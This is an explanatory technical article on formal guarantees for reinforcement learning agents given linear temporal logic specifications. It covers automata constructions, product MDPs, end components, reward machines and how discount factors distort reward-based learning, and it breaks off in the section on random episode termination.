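# Verifying reinforcement learning agents against temporal logic specifications, and why the guarantees usually hold only in the limit

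## What does it mean for a learning agent to satisfy a temporal logic specification?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and observing what follows. Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on behaviour over time, such as "never touch the hazard" or "keep returning to the charger". Computer scientists first used it to specify programs and other systems, and researchers now also use it to set tasks for learning agents. A formula has an exact meaning, so researchers can sometimes prove whether an agent satisfies it. However, most of these proofs concern an agent that learns forever, and they don't show how good the agent is at any particular moment of its training.

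### Markov decision processes, policies and runs

Researchers usually model the agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, an initial state, and the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a. These probabilities do not depend on earlier history. Most theorems assume finitely many states and actions.

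A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent one may use everything that has happened so far, and either kind may choose at random. Following a policy in an MDP generates a run, which is an infinite sequence of states and actions. The probability that a run starts with a given finite sequence is the product of the probabilities of the steps in that sequence. These products determine the probability of every set of runs that a temporal formula can describe.

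*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives a four-state example that illustrates most of what follows. We can call the states start, goal, dead end and waiting room. At the start, the agent can either gamble, which leads to the goal or the dead end with probability ½ each, or go to the waiting room. At each step in the waiting room, whatever the agent does, it moves to the goal with a small probability ε and otherwise stays put. It can never leave the goal or the dead end.

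### Why designers want formulas

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer assigns a numerical reward to states and actions, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Over an infinite run that total could be infinite, so designers usually multiply the reward received after t steps by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Training is divided into episodes, and the agent returns to the initial state after each one. During an episode, the agent has to balance exploration (trying new actions to gather information) against exploitation (repeating the best actions found so far). *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) calls this balance a core concept of reinforcement learning.

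Good rewards are hard to write. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that has to carry boxes without hitting anything. Its designer must decide when to reward the robot, how large the penalty for a collision should be relative to the reward for a successful move, and how finely to grade partial progress. In their view, this mixes up stating the task with helping the agent learn it. A formula such as "eventually at the target, and always clear of obstacles" only states the task.

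Some tasks cannot be captured by a reward that depends only on the current state and action. If a robot must go to a place t and then return to its starting point, moving along a corridor toward t is progress on the way out but not on the way back, yet such a reward is the same in both cases. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) adds that a policy learned from many small local rewards is hard to understand because its overall purpose is hard to express.

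Formulas are exact only about what the designer wrote down. Penn ASSET's *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a University of Pennsylvania project page, gives the example of a kitchen task, "always (not spill) and eventually (cooked pasta)". A robot that never spills satisfies this formula even if it takes a year to cook the pasta or leaves the stove on. Ambadkar (2026), in a thesis summary also called *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, says that coarse or under-specified formulas often limit the approach's usefulness. Many algorithms also turn the formula back into a reward for the agent to learn from, and the policy with the highest reward need not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes this about its own construction.

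### Linear temporal logic and the satisfaction probability

The most common language for such formulas is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It starts from atomic propositions, plain statements that are true or false in each state, such as *up*, *goal* or *charger*. A labelling function records which of them hold in which state and so turns a run of the MDP into an infinite sequence of labels. Formulas combine the propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and four temporal operators:

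- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the next step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step.

"Next" and "until" would be enough, since F φ is short for *true* U φ, and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, translate three classic exercises of the field. Balancing a pole on a cart is G *up*. Driving an underpowered car to the top of a hill is F *goal*. Swinging up a pendulum and holding it there is F G *up*: the pendulum may fall any number of times, but from some moment on it must stay up forever. The order of the operators matters. G F *charger* means that at every moment another visit to the charger still lies ahead, so the robot returns infinitely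 often, whereas a robot that satisfies F G *charger* eventually parks there for good. The errand to t and back to s becomes F (*t* ∧ F *s*). To carry it out the agent must remember whether it has been to t yet, and for this reason the best policy for an LTL formula is in general history-dependent. (An automaton that tracks progress on the formula can supply the memory.)

A single run either satisfies a formula φ or violates it, but chance affects which run a policy produces. The satisfaction probability of φ under a policy π is therefore defined as the probability that a run produced by π satisfies φ. An optimal policy has the highest satisfaction probability the MDP allows. This definition is standard, and *SpecRLBench* (2026), a recent benchmark of how well such agents generalise, uses it.

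In the four-state example, the gamble satisfies F *goal* with probability ½, and the waiting room satisfies it with probability 1. A run that stays in the waiting room forever violates the formula, but such a run has probability zero. A satisfaction probability of 1 does not limit how long a run can take to reach the goal. If ε is 0.01, about 37% of runs are still waiting after 100 steps.

With "always", the definition can fail to distinguish a reliable policy from a poor one. A balancing policy that drops the pole with probability one in a million at every step keeps it up for 10,000 steps about 99% of the time. Over an infinite run, though, the pole eventually falls with probability 1, so the satisfaction probability of G *up* is 0, the same as for a policy that drops the pole at once.

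### Which formulas a finite run can settle

Nobody ever observes an infinite run, so it matters a good deal how much a finite stretch can reveal. Zohar Manna and Pnueli sorted temporal properties into a hierarchy of classes along these lines. Yang and colleagues give an example for each:

| Class | Requirement | Example | What a finite run can settle in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitary | A fixed number of steps decides the matter | a ∧ X a | Everything, after two steps |
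| Safety | Something always holds | G a | Violation only |
| Guarantee | Something eventually happens | F a | Fulfilment only |
| Obligation | A logical combination of safety and guarantee formulas | F a ∧ G b | Violation of the G b part |
| Recurrence | Something happens infinitely often | G F a | Nothing |
| Persistence | Something fails only finitely often | F G a | Nothing |
| Reactivity | A logical combination of recurrence and persistence formulas | G F a ∧ F G b | Nothing |

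(The name of the "guarantee" class means only that something is sure to happen eventually, and is unrelated to guarantees about learning algorithms.) Reactivity is the widest class, and *A Simple Rewrite System for the Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023) restates the theorem that every LTL formula is equivalent to a reactivity formula. Automata theory also calls the reactivity properties omega-regular. They are the requirements on infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognise, including some that LTL cannot express.

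A second, coarser classification distinguishes safety properties from liveness properties. A liveness property, such as F *goal*, G F *charger* or F G *up*, is one that the agent can still satisfy after any finite run. A program monitoring the system can catch a safety violation when it happens, but, as *Reactive Safety* (2011) points out, no finite observation can establish that a liveness property has failed.

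The finitary formulas are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee formulas. *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025) identifies them with the formulas whose only temporal operator is "next". They are clumsy to write in LTL, where "a holds for 100 steps" takes a conjunction of 100 terms, but they include any requirement with a fixed deadline. For example, "reach the goal within 200 steps" is finitary, but "reach the goal" without a deadline is not. Yang and colleagues proved that an algorithm can give a guarantee about its policy after finitely many samples in every environment if and only if the formula is finitary.

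### Checking a known model, learning in an unknown one

This kind of verification predates its use in learning. In probabilistic model checking, an engineer specifies the whole MDP, including its transition probabilities, and a program computes the probability that a temporal formula holds. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) dates the first algorithms to the 1980s and lists PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset among the mature tools. The tutorial in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows that Storm can also return a policy that attains the computed value.

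If the checker knows the transition probabilities, it can evaluate an infinite run without simulating it. Let x be the probability of eventually reaching the goal from the waiting room. The next step reaches the goal with probability ε and otherwise leaves the agent in the waiting room, so x = ε + (1 − ε)x, which gives x = 1 for every ε > 0. The checker picks the waiting room because the gamble reaches the goal with probability only ½.

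A learning agent faces the same MDP, but under the standard assumption, as Jothimurugan and colleagues describe it, the agent knows the states, the actions and its initial state but not the transition probabilities. It learns by using a simulator or the real robot, with two operations. *Reset* returns it to the initial state, and *step* takes an action and draws the next state at random. An agent that gambles many times will find that it reaches the goal about half the time. Some theoretical work, including that of Yang and colleagues, also considers learners that can sample from any state without having to travel there.

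Estimates from samples always carry some error, and over infinite runs even a tiny error can have a large effect. If ε were exactly zero, the agent could never leave the waiting room, and the room's value would drop from 1 to 0. An agent that has spent 10,000 steps there without leaving cannot tell whether ε is zero or positive. Theorems about learning therefore have to give weaker guarantees than a model checker does, and several kinds are standard in the literature.

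### Four kinds of guarantee

The kind of theorem that covers an algorithm determines what an engineer can conclude from checking a training run at, say, step 10,000.

| Guarantee | Definition | What it tells the engineer at step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No violation at any step | The agent never breaks a given safety formula, during training or after it | The agent has not broken the formula and will not do so at the next step, if the assumptions hold; nothing about progress on the task |
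| PAC ("probably approximately correct") | After a computable number N of samples, the policy is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ | If N is 10,000 or less, the policy is good enough with confidence 1 − δ; otherwise, how many samples are still to come |
| Regret bound | The shortfall in satisfaction probability, summed over all episodes so far, stays below a known function of their number | A ceiling on the average shortfall up to now; nothing definite about the current policy |
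| Asymptotic | With probability 1, the satisfaction probability of the learned policies approaches the optimum as the number of learning steps goes to infinity | Nothing |

Reinforcement learning does not by default guarantee that an agent will never violate its specification. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) observe that agents trained to maximise reward may behave unsafely during and after learning, so they add a separate component, a shield, to enforce the formula. This kind of guarantee suits only safety formulas. No finite stretch of behaviour can violate a liveness formula, so "no violation so far" would be true of every agent, including one that never moves.

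The PAC guarantee comes closest to what an engineer would ask for (here ε is an error tolerance, no longer the exit probability of the waiting room). N may depend on ε, δ and the number of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the agent does not know them and could not work out when to stop. For ordinary reward problems with a fixed episode length, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) gives the best possible rate as SAH³/ε² episodes, up to constants and logarithms, where S and A count the states and actions and H is the length of an episode. With ten states, two actions, ten-step episodes and ε = 0.1, this is already about two million episodes. The guarantee also does not require the agent to improve once it has reached the tolerance. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) points out that a PAC algorithm may remain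 ε/2 short of the optimum in every episode, and that many such algorithms are designed to stop learning when they are close enough.

Regret measures performance over the whole training period. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, define it for LTL as R(K) = Σ (v* − v_k), where v* is the optimal satisfaction probability, v_k is the satisfaction probability of the policy used in episode k, and the sum runs over the first K episodes. They call an algorithm regret-free if R(K)/K tends to zero. They prefer regret bounds to asymptotic theorems because a user can stop training when the average shortfall is small enough.

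However, low average regret can hide repeated failures. Suppose an agent behaves optimally except in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the square numbers, where its policy has no chance of satisfying a formula that an optimal policy satisfies with certainty. After 10,000 episodes it has failed 100 times, so its average regret is 0.01, and the average continues to fall even though the failures never end. Dann and colleagues prove that good regret bounds are compatible with this sort of behaviour, and give the example of a medical algorithm that could assign the worst possible treatment to infinitely many patients.

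An asymptotic guarantee rules that out, since the shortfall must shrink to zero and stay small. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) writes this as J(πₙ) → J* with probability 1 as n → ∞, where πₙ is the policy that the algorithm outputs at iteration n and J(πₙ) is its satisfaction probability. For any tolerance, there is some step after which the policy stays within it, but the definition does not specify which step. The engineer therefore learns nothing from the guarantee about the policy at step 10,000, because replacing the first 10,000 policies with arbitrary bad ones would not change the limit.

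The theorem also covers only the policy that the algorithm would output, and the agent may behave differently during training. The learner in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) has an asymptotic guarantee, but it takes occasional random actions throughout training to explore. Even so, Chang and Bansal call an asymptotic guarantee "close to the best one can hope for" with temporal formulas. PAC guarantees are impossible for LTL in general, and where they exist for restricted classes, they depend on a quantity the agent cannot observe, such as the smallest transition probability in the environment.

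These guarantees cannot simply be ranked from weakest to strongest. Dann and colleagues show that neither a PAC guarantee nor a regret bound implies convergence to an optimal policy. If each learned policy runs for one episode, convergence makes the average shortfall approach zero, but it does not determine how quickly.

### Three limits

In this literature, "in the limit" can mean three different things, so a claim that an agent "satisfies the formula in the limit" is ambiguous unless the reader knows which meaning is intended.

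One limit concerns the length of the run. The policy stays fixed, and the formula is true or false of the whole infinite run. This limit is part of the meaning of LTL and has nothing to do with learning. It also arose when the model checker solved x = ε + (1 − ε)x. It plays no role for finitary formulas.

Another limit involves a parameter of the reward, often the discount factor. Yang and colleagues describe a family of algorithms that replace the formula with a reward that depends on this parameter. As the parameter approaches a limit value, the best policy for the reward becomes the best policy for the formula, but at any fixed value the two policies can differ.

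The last quantity is the number of learning steps, which goes to infinity in an asymptotic guarantee. As it grows, the agent's estimates improve and its policy approaches the best one for whatever objective it actually has.

Progress in one of these does not make up for a shortfall in another. Suppose that in the four-state example the exit probability from the waiting room is 0.01, each step at the goal earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Gambling then has an expected discounted return of 4.5, and waiting has one of about 0.74. An agent that learns from this reward will therefore converge on gambling however long it trains, even though gambling satisfies F *goal* only half the time and waiting would satisfy it with probability 1. To converge on a policy that is optimal for the formula, an algorithm must also move the discount factor toward 1. *Reinforcement Learning with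 LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* does this by approximately solving a sequence of discounted problems whose discount factors approach 1.

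## How is a formula turned into a problem an agent can learn?

A formula is true or false of a whole infinite run, but a reinforcement learning algorithm chooses an action at every step and needs feedback that depends on the current state. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how most papers turn a formula into a problem such an algorithm can learn. The designer translates the formula into an automaton, combines the automaton with the environment into a larger MDP, attaches rewards to that MDP, and runs an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning on it. If the designer picks a suitable kind of automaton, the first two steps preserve the formula's meaning, and only the rewards introduce approximation.

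### Why the agent needs memory

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives an example of a task that an agent without memory cannot complete, in which a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. On the road, the car can drive on or turn into the station, and from the station it returns to the road. Under a memoryless policy, the car has the same probability of turning in at every step on the road. If that probability is zero, the car never visits the station, and if it is positive, the car visits infinitely often with probability 1. Every memoryless policy therefore satisfies the formula with probability 0, although a car that remembers whether it has visited the station can satisfy it with certainty.

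The car only needs to remember whether it has visited the station zero times, once or more than once, rather than its whole history. An automaton can store this kind of summary. It has finitely many states and starts in a fixed one. At each step it reads the current label and moves to a next state that depends on its current state and the label. Software can translate LTL formulas into automata. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), for example, uses Rabinizer 4.

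### Büchi and Rabin automata

An infinite run has no last state, so whether an automaton accepts it depends on which states the run visits infinitely often. A Büchi automaton has a set of accepting states and accepts a run that visits at least one of them infinitely often. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs of sets of states, (A₁, R₁), (A₂, R₂) and so on. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits some state in Aᵢ infinitely often and every state in Rᵢ only finitely often.

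An automaton is deterministic if each state and label lead to exactly one next state. This suits a learning agent because it can update the automaton's state without making any choices. However, no deterministic Büchi automaton can express F G a ("from some moment on, a holds forever"). Suppose one could. If a holds at every step, the automaton must reach an accepting state after finitely many steps. Now let a fail once and then hold again. The run could still satisfy F G a, so the automaton must reach an accepting state again, after which a can fail once more. If this repeats forever, the run visits accepting states infinitely often, so the automaton accepts it, even though a fails infinitely often and the run therefore violates the formula.

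A deterministic Rabin automaton can express F G a with two states, one for "a held at the last step" and one for "a failed at the last step". It accepts a run that visits "held" infinitely often and "failed" only finitely often. Deterministic Rabin automata can express every omega-regular objective, and early work on learning from LTL used them. But in the worst case their size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, as Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening note in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019).

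A Rabin automaton with several pairs also causes trouble for a learner. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot on a two-by-two grid that must settle in either of two goal cells and never enter a forbidden cell. The robot's first move can take it to one of the goals at random, and it can then stay there forever, satisfying the formula with probability 1. The Rabin automaton has one pair for each goal. If the designer bases the rewards on only one pair, a robot that lands on the other goal earns the most reward by moving on, and it may then enter the forbidden cell. When both goals are equally likely, this robot satisfies the formula with probability only ⅔.

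### Why ordinary nondeterminism fails, and what replaces it

In a nondeterministic automaton, the same state and label may allow several next states, and the automaton accepts a run if at least one way of choosing among them leads to acceptance. This nondeterminism lets Büchi automata express every omega-regular objective. However, the right choice may depend on labels the agent has not yet seen.

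Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where an agent fails with probability 1 because it has to make the automaton's guesses as it goes along. The environment produces the letters a and b at random, each with probability ½. The automaton accepts every sequence of letters, but at each step it has to guess the next letter, and it cannot continue after a wrong guess. Every sequence has a correct series of guesses, so the true probability of acceptance is 1. But an agent that must guess each letter before seeing it gets through n steps with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so its chance of guessing correctly forever is 0. Hahn and colleagues call an automaton "good for MDPs" if, in every finite MDP, the best probability an agent can reach by choosing step by step equals the true optimum.

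Limit-deterministic Büchi automata (LDBAs) have this property if the designer uses a suitable construction. Such an automaton has an initial part and an accepting part. The accepting part is deterministic and contains all the accepting states, and the automaton never leaves it after entering. In the constructions that learning algorithms generally use, the initial part is also deterministic, and the only free choices are jumps from the initial part to the accepting part. The automaton reads no label when it jumps, and it jumps at most once in a run.

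An LDBA for F G a needs three states: undecided, committed and failed. It starts in "undecided" and can stay there whatever the labels are, or jump at any moment to "committed", the only accepting state. It stays in "committed" as long as a holds, but if a fails even once, it moves to "failed" and stays there. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) describes the jump as the agent deciding when it believes it can keep a true from then on.

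The designer turns each jump into an extra action, usually written ε. When the agent takes an ε-action, the automaton changes state but the environment does not. The agent can therefore learn when to jump the same way it learns where to move.

The agent can guess wrong by jumping too early. If a fails once after the jump and then holds forever, the run satisfies F G a but the automaton rejects it. The automaton also rejects the run if the agent never jumps. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that the agent cannot take back a wrong guess, but can make a better one in the next episode. In a finite MDP, having to jump does not lower the highest achievable probability of satisfying the formula. With probability 1, a run that satisfies F G a eventually stays within a set of states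 where a holds. Once the agent is in that set, it can jump and choose only actions that keep it there.

Jumps make learning harder because their number can be exponential in the size of the nondeterministic automaton from which the LDBA was built (Hahn et al., 2019). A model checker can find the right jump by working backwards from the accepting states, but a learner has to try them out. Hahn and colleagues therefore propose "slim" automata, which never allow more than two next states and are still good for MDPs. LDBAs are still commonly used, for example in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026).

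### The product MDP

The product MDP runs the environment and the automaton side by side. Each of its states is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the environment and q is a state of the automaton. When the agent takes an ordinary action a, the probability of moving from (s, q) to (s′, q′) is P(s, a, s′) if the automaton moves from q to q′ on reading the label of s′, and 0 otherwise. When the agent takes an ε-action, it moves from (s, q) to (s, q′) with probability 1, where q′ is the target of the jump. A state (s, q) is accepting if q is accepting. (Some papers, including that of Bozkurt and colleagues, have the automaton read the label of s instead, which delays it by one step.)

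The second component of the pair gives the agent the memory it lacked. In the product, the car at the petrol station can choose its action from its current state alone, because that state also records how many times the car has visited. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) notes that deterministic memoryless policies on the product are sufficient, so the agent can search a finite set of policies instead of all the history-dependent ones.

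The product's definition uses the transition probabilities, but a learner can move through the product without knowing them. It takes a step in the environment, observes the new state and its label, and looks up the automaton's next state. Hasanbeig and colleagues track the automaton this way during learning and never build the whole product.

### A robot that has to keep charging

Suppose that a robot has to return to a charger infinitely often and must never fall into a pit. If a means "at the charger" and b means "in the pit", the formula is (G F a) ∧ (G ¬b). The environment has four states:

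| State | Label | Action | Next state and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | none | dash | charger 0.8, pit 0.2 |
| start | none | creep | charger 0.09, start 0.9, pit 0.01 |
| charger | a | leave | yard 1 |
| yard | none | rest | yard 1 |
| yard | none | creep | charger 0.5, yard 0.5 |
| yard | none | dash | charger 0.99, pit 0.01 |
| pit | b | climb | start 1 |

The automaton has three states. It begins in "seeking", and "charged" is its only accepting state.

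| Automaton state | Label is empty | Label contains a but not b | Label contains b |
|---|---|---|---|
| seeking | seeking | charged | failed |
| charged (accepting) | seeking | charged | failed |
| failed | failed | failed | failed |

This automaton is deterministic, so the robot needs no ε-actions. *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) uses a similar formula with two places to revisit, and its automaton needs no ε-actions either.

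Four environment states and three automaton states give 12 pairs, but the robot can reach only seven of them from (start, seeking), counting that pair itself. Before any fall, it can be in (start, seeking), (charger, charged) or (yard, seeking). A fall takes it to (pit, failed). It can climb out and reach (start, failed), (charger, failed) and (yard, failed), but it can never return to a pair without "failed". The charger therefore appears in two product states, (charger, charged), where the robot can still satisfy the formula, and (charger, failed), where it has already violated it.

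### Accepting end components

An end component is a set of product states with one or more permitted actions for each state. These actions must never lead out of the set, and they must let the agent get from any state in the set to any other. An end component is accepting if it contains an accepting state.

In the robot's product, the states (charger, charged) and (yard, seeking) form an accepting end component if the permitted actions are leaving the charger and resting or creeping in the yard. Dashing in the yard is excluded because it can end in the pit. The state (yard, seeking) with only the action "rest" is a non-accepting end component, and so are the four "failed" states together. The state (start, seeking) belongs to no end component because both of its actions can lead to the pit.

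With probability 1, a run eventually settles in an end component, meaning that the states and actions it uses infinitely often form one. Suppose that a run uses some action in some state infinitely often, and that this action leads to a state x with probability p > 0. The chance of missing x in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to zero, so with probability 1 the run also visits x infinitely often. It follows that, with probability 1, the product accepts a run exactly when the run settles in an accepting end component. This is a standard theorem, which Hahn and colleagues trace to Luca de Alfaro's 1998 doctoral thesis.

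"Settles in" must mean that the run keeps using all the states and actions of the component. A robot that rests forever in the yard stays inside the larger component but settles in the smaller one, where it never charges. It can easily avoid this by choosing each permitted action with some positive probability whenever it has a choice. It then visits every state of the larger component infinitely often with probability 1.

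An agent that reaches an accepting end component can therefore satisfy the formula with probability 1 from then on. The highest probability of satisfying the formula equals the highest probability of reaching such a component, so the original task becomes a reachability problem.

For the robot, the value of (charger, charged) and (yard, seeking) is 1, and the value of every "failed" state is 0. Let v be the value of (start, seeking). Dashing reaches the charger with probability 0.8. Creeping gives v = 0.09 + 0.9v, so v = 0.9. The best policy is therefore to creep from the start, leave the charger whenever the robot arrives there, and creep back from the yard. This policy satisfies the formula with probability 0.9. If the robot always dashed in the yard instead, it would satisfy the formula with probability 0, like the balancing policy with a tiny risk of dropping the pole at every step.

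### What the learner does not know

Whether a set of states forms an end component depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. If creeping in the yard reached the charger with probability 0.001 instead of 0.5, the robot would have the same accepting end component and the same best satisfaction probability of 0.9. The probabilities at the start affect only the chance of reaching that component.

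However, a very unlikely transition can eliminate an accepting end component. Suppose creeping in the yard also had a one-in-a-million chance of ending in the pit. Every way back to the charger would then carry some risk. A robot that returned infinitely often would eventually fall with probability 1, and one that stopped returning would violate G F a. The robot could no longer reach any accepting end component, and its best satisfaction probability would drop from 0.9 to 0.

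A learner therefore usually cannot identify the accepting end components. Bozkurt and colleagues assume that their agent does not even know which transition probabilities are non-zero. As in the waiting room, samples alone cannot distinguish a very small probability from zero. The agent knows the automaton, so it can tell when it visits an accepting state, but it cannot be sure it can keep returning. Most algorithms therefore reward visits to accepting states and leave the agent to discover which ones it can keep revisiting forever.

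### Reward machines

A reward machine also gives the agent a finite memory, but it produces rewards instead of accepting or rejecting runs. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite-state machine that updates its state based on events in the environment and outputs the reward function that applies at each step. In one example, a robot has to fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine changes state when the robot gets the coffee. If the robot then reaches the office, it receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. If it steps on a decoration at any point, the episode ends without a reward.

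Reaching the office earns a reward only if the robot already has coffee, so the reward depends on the robot's history. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore pair the environment state with the machine state, as in the product MDP. In the combined MDP, the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A machine can distinguish histories only if finitely many regular expressions can describe the differences. It can record whether the robot has visited a room at least three times, but it cannot count visits without limit.

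Replacing a formula with rewards often requires the memory. Suppose the car at the petrol station receives rewards that depend only on the current transition, and it maximises its average reward per step over an infinite run. A single visit to the station doesn't affect this average, so a car that visits once and then drives on forever has the same average as a car that never visits. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* uses this argument to show that no such reward function works, and gives a three-state reward machine that does.

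The same paper constructs a reward machine for every omega-regular objective, such that any policy with the best average reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the objective. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the designer also knows the accepting end components in advance, and the machine can give a reward of 1 for each step inside one. In the robot example, this rule alone would also reward a robot that rests in the yard forever. The construction therefore fixes one action for each state of the component, such as leaving the charger and creeping in the yard, and stops the rewards if the robot does anything else.

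If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine also has to record every transition seen so far and infer where the accepting end components seem to be, which makes the machine exponentially larger. The record may mislead at first, since a set of states can look like an end component until a rare transition leads out of it. With probability 1, the agent eventually sees every possible result of the actions it keeps using, but it cannot tell when it has seen them all.

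## Why does a reward reproduce the formula only as a parameter approaches its limit?

After building the product MDP, the designer must still choose the agent's rewards. Discounting can make the obvious choice, rewarding visits to accepting states, lead the agent to prefer the wrong policy however long it trains, as the four-state example in the first section showed.

### Q-learning and the cost of delay

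Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. It estimates the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes a in s and acts as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes a step, receives a reward r and arrives in s′, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The learned policy takes the action with the highest estimate. The correct values solve the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

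Suppose the formula is F *goal* and the agent has two actions. Action A reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise traps the agent. Action B always reaches the goal but takes 20 steps. The agent receives a reward of 1 on arrival, discounted to γ^k if it arrives after k steps. With γ = 0.95, A is worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and B is worth 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.358. The agent therefore chooses A, although B satisfies the formula with probability 1.

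B is worth more only if γ²⁰ > 0.9γ, which means γ must exceed about 0.9945. If B took 200 steps, the threshold would be about 0.9995, and with 2,000 steps it would be about 0.99995. No γ below 1 is high enough for every path length.

The charging robot from the previous section can make a worse mistake. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 whenever it is at the charger, again with γ = 0.95. Creeping back from the yard takes two steps on average, while dashing takes one step but ends in the pit 1% of the time. Starting from the charger, a robot that always dashes earns about 9.4 and one that always creeps earns about 7.1. The robot therefore learns to dash, and it eventually falls into the pit with probability 1. Creeping earns more only if γ is above about 0.99.

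### Why a discount factor close to 1 is not enough

In both examples, a high enough discount factor fixes the problem. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014), an early proposal, relied on this. It translated the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton and gave each pair (Aᵢ, Rᵢ) its own reward function. The agent receives a positive reward in Aᵢ, which it should keep visiting, a negative reward in Rᵢ, and no reward elsewhere. The designer runs the learning algorithm once for each pair and checks the resulting policies.

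Sadigh and colleagues stated a theorem for the case where some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. According to the theorem, the algorithm finds such a policy for at least one pair, provided that γ is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough.

Hahn and colleagues disproved this with two counterexamples. One is the two-by-two grid from the previous section, where no reward based on a single Rabin pair works. In the other, the automaton has a single pair whose set R is empty, so the penalty never applies and increasing it has no effect. The agent has to keep returning to green cells without ever entering a blue one. One action guarantees this. Another is risky but lets the agent collect rewards more often if it goes well. When it goes well more than half the time, the policy with the highest average reward takes the risk.

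*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* has a simpler example of the same kind. A safe action leads to a loop that passes through an accepting state every second step. A risky action leads with probability p to an accepting state where the agent can stay forever, and otherwise to a dead end. If each visit to an accepting state earns 1, the safe action is worth 1/(1 − γ²) and the risky one p/(1 − γ), so the risky action is worth more whenever γ > 1/p − 1. The paper states that the risky action is worth more at every γ when p > ½, but its own formula gives this threshold. With p = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the risky action is worth 90 and the safe one about 50.

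Here a higher discount factor makes things worse, because as γ approaches 1, the comparison depends more on how often the agent visits accepting states, but the formula only requires that the visits never stop.

The logically constrained method of Hasanbeig and colleagues has the same flaw. It uses an LDBA instead of a Rabin automaton and gives a fixed reward at accepting states, with a constant discount factor. An LDBA has no pairs to choose between, so the method avoids the grid counterexample. However, the agent still gets more reward by visiting accepting states more often, so the other counterexample still applies.

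### Ending the episode at random

Hahn and colleagues fixed the reward by adding a sink state t to the product MDP. Whenever the agent makes an accepting transition, it moves to the sink with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is between 0 and 1, and otherwise continues as before. The agent can never leave the sink, and only the sink gives a reward, so the agent tries to maximise its probability of getting there. A learner can simulate this without knowing any transition probabilities by tossing a biased coin after each accepting transition.

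A run with n accepting transitions reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζⁿ. If the accepting transitions never stop, this probability tends to 1, however rare they are.

But runs that violate the formula can still reach the sink if they make some accepting transitions first. If the charging robot always dashes in the yard, it satisfies the formula with probability 0, but it visits the charger about 100 times on average before it falls. Starting from the charger, it reaches the sink with probability (1 − ζ)/(1 − 0.99ζ), which is about 0.50 for ζ = 0.99, 0.09 for ζ = 0.999 and 0.01 for ζ = 0.9999. With ζ = 0.99, dashing would therefore score higher than a policy that satisfied the formula with probability 0.4 and otherwise fell at once.

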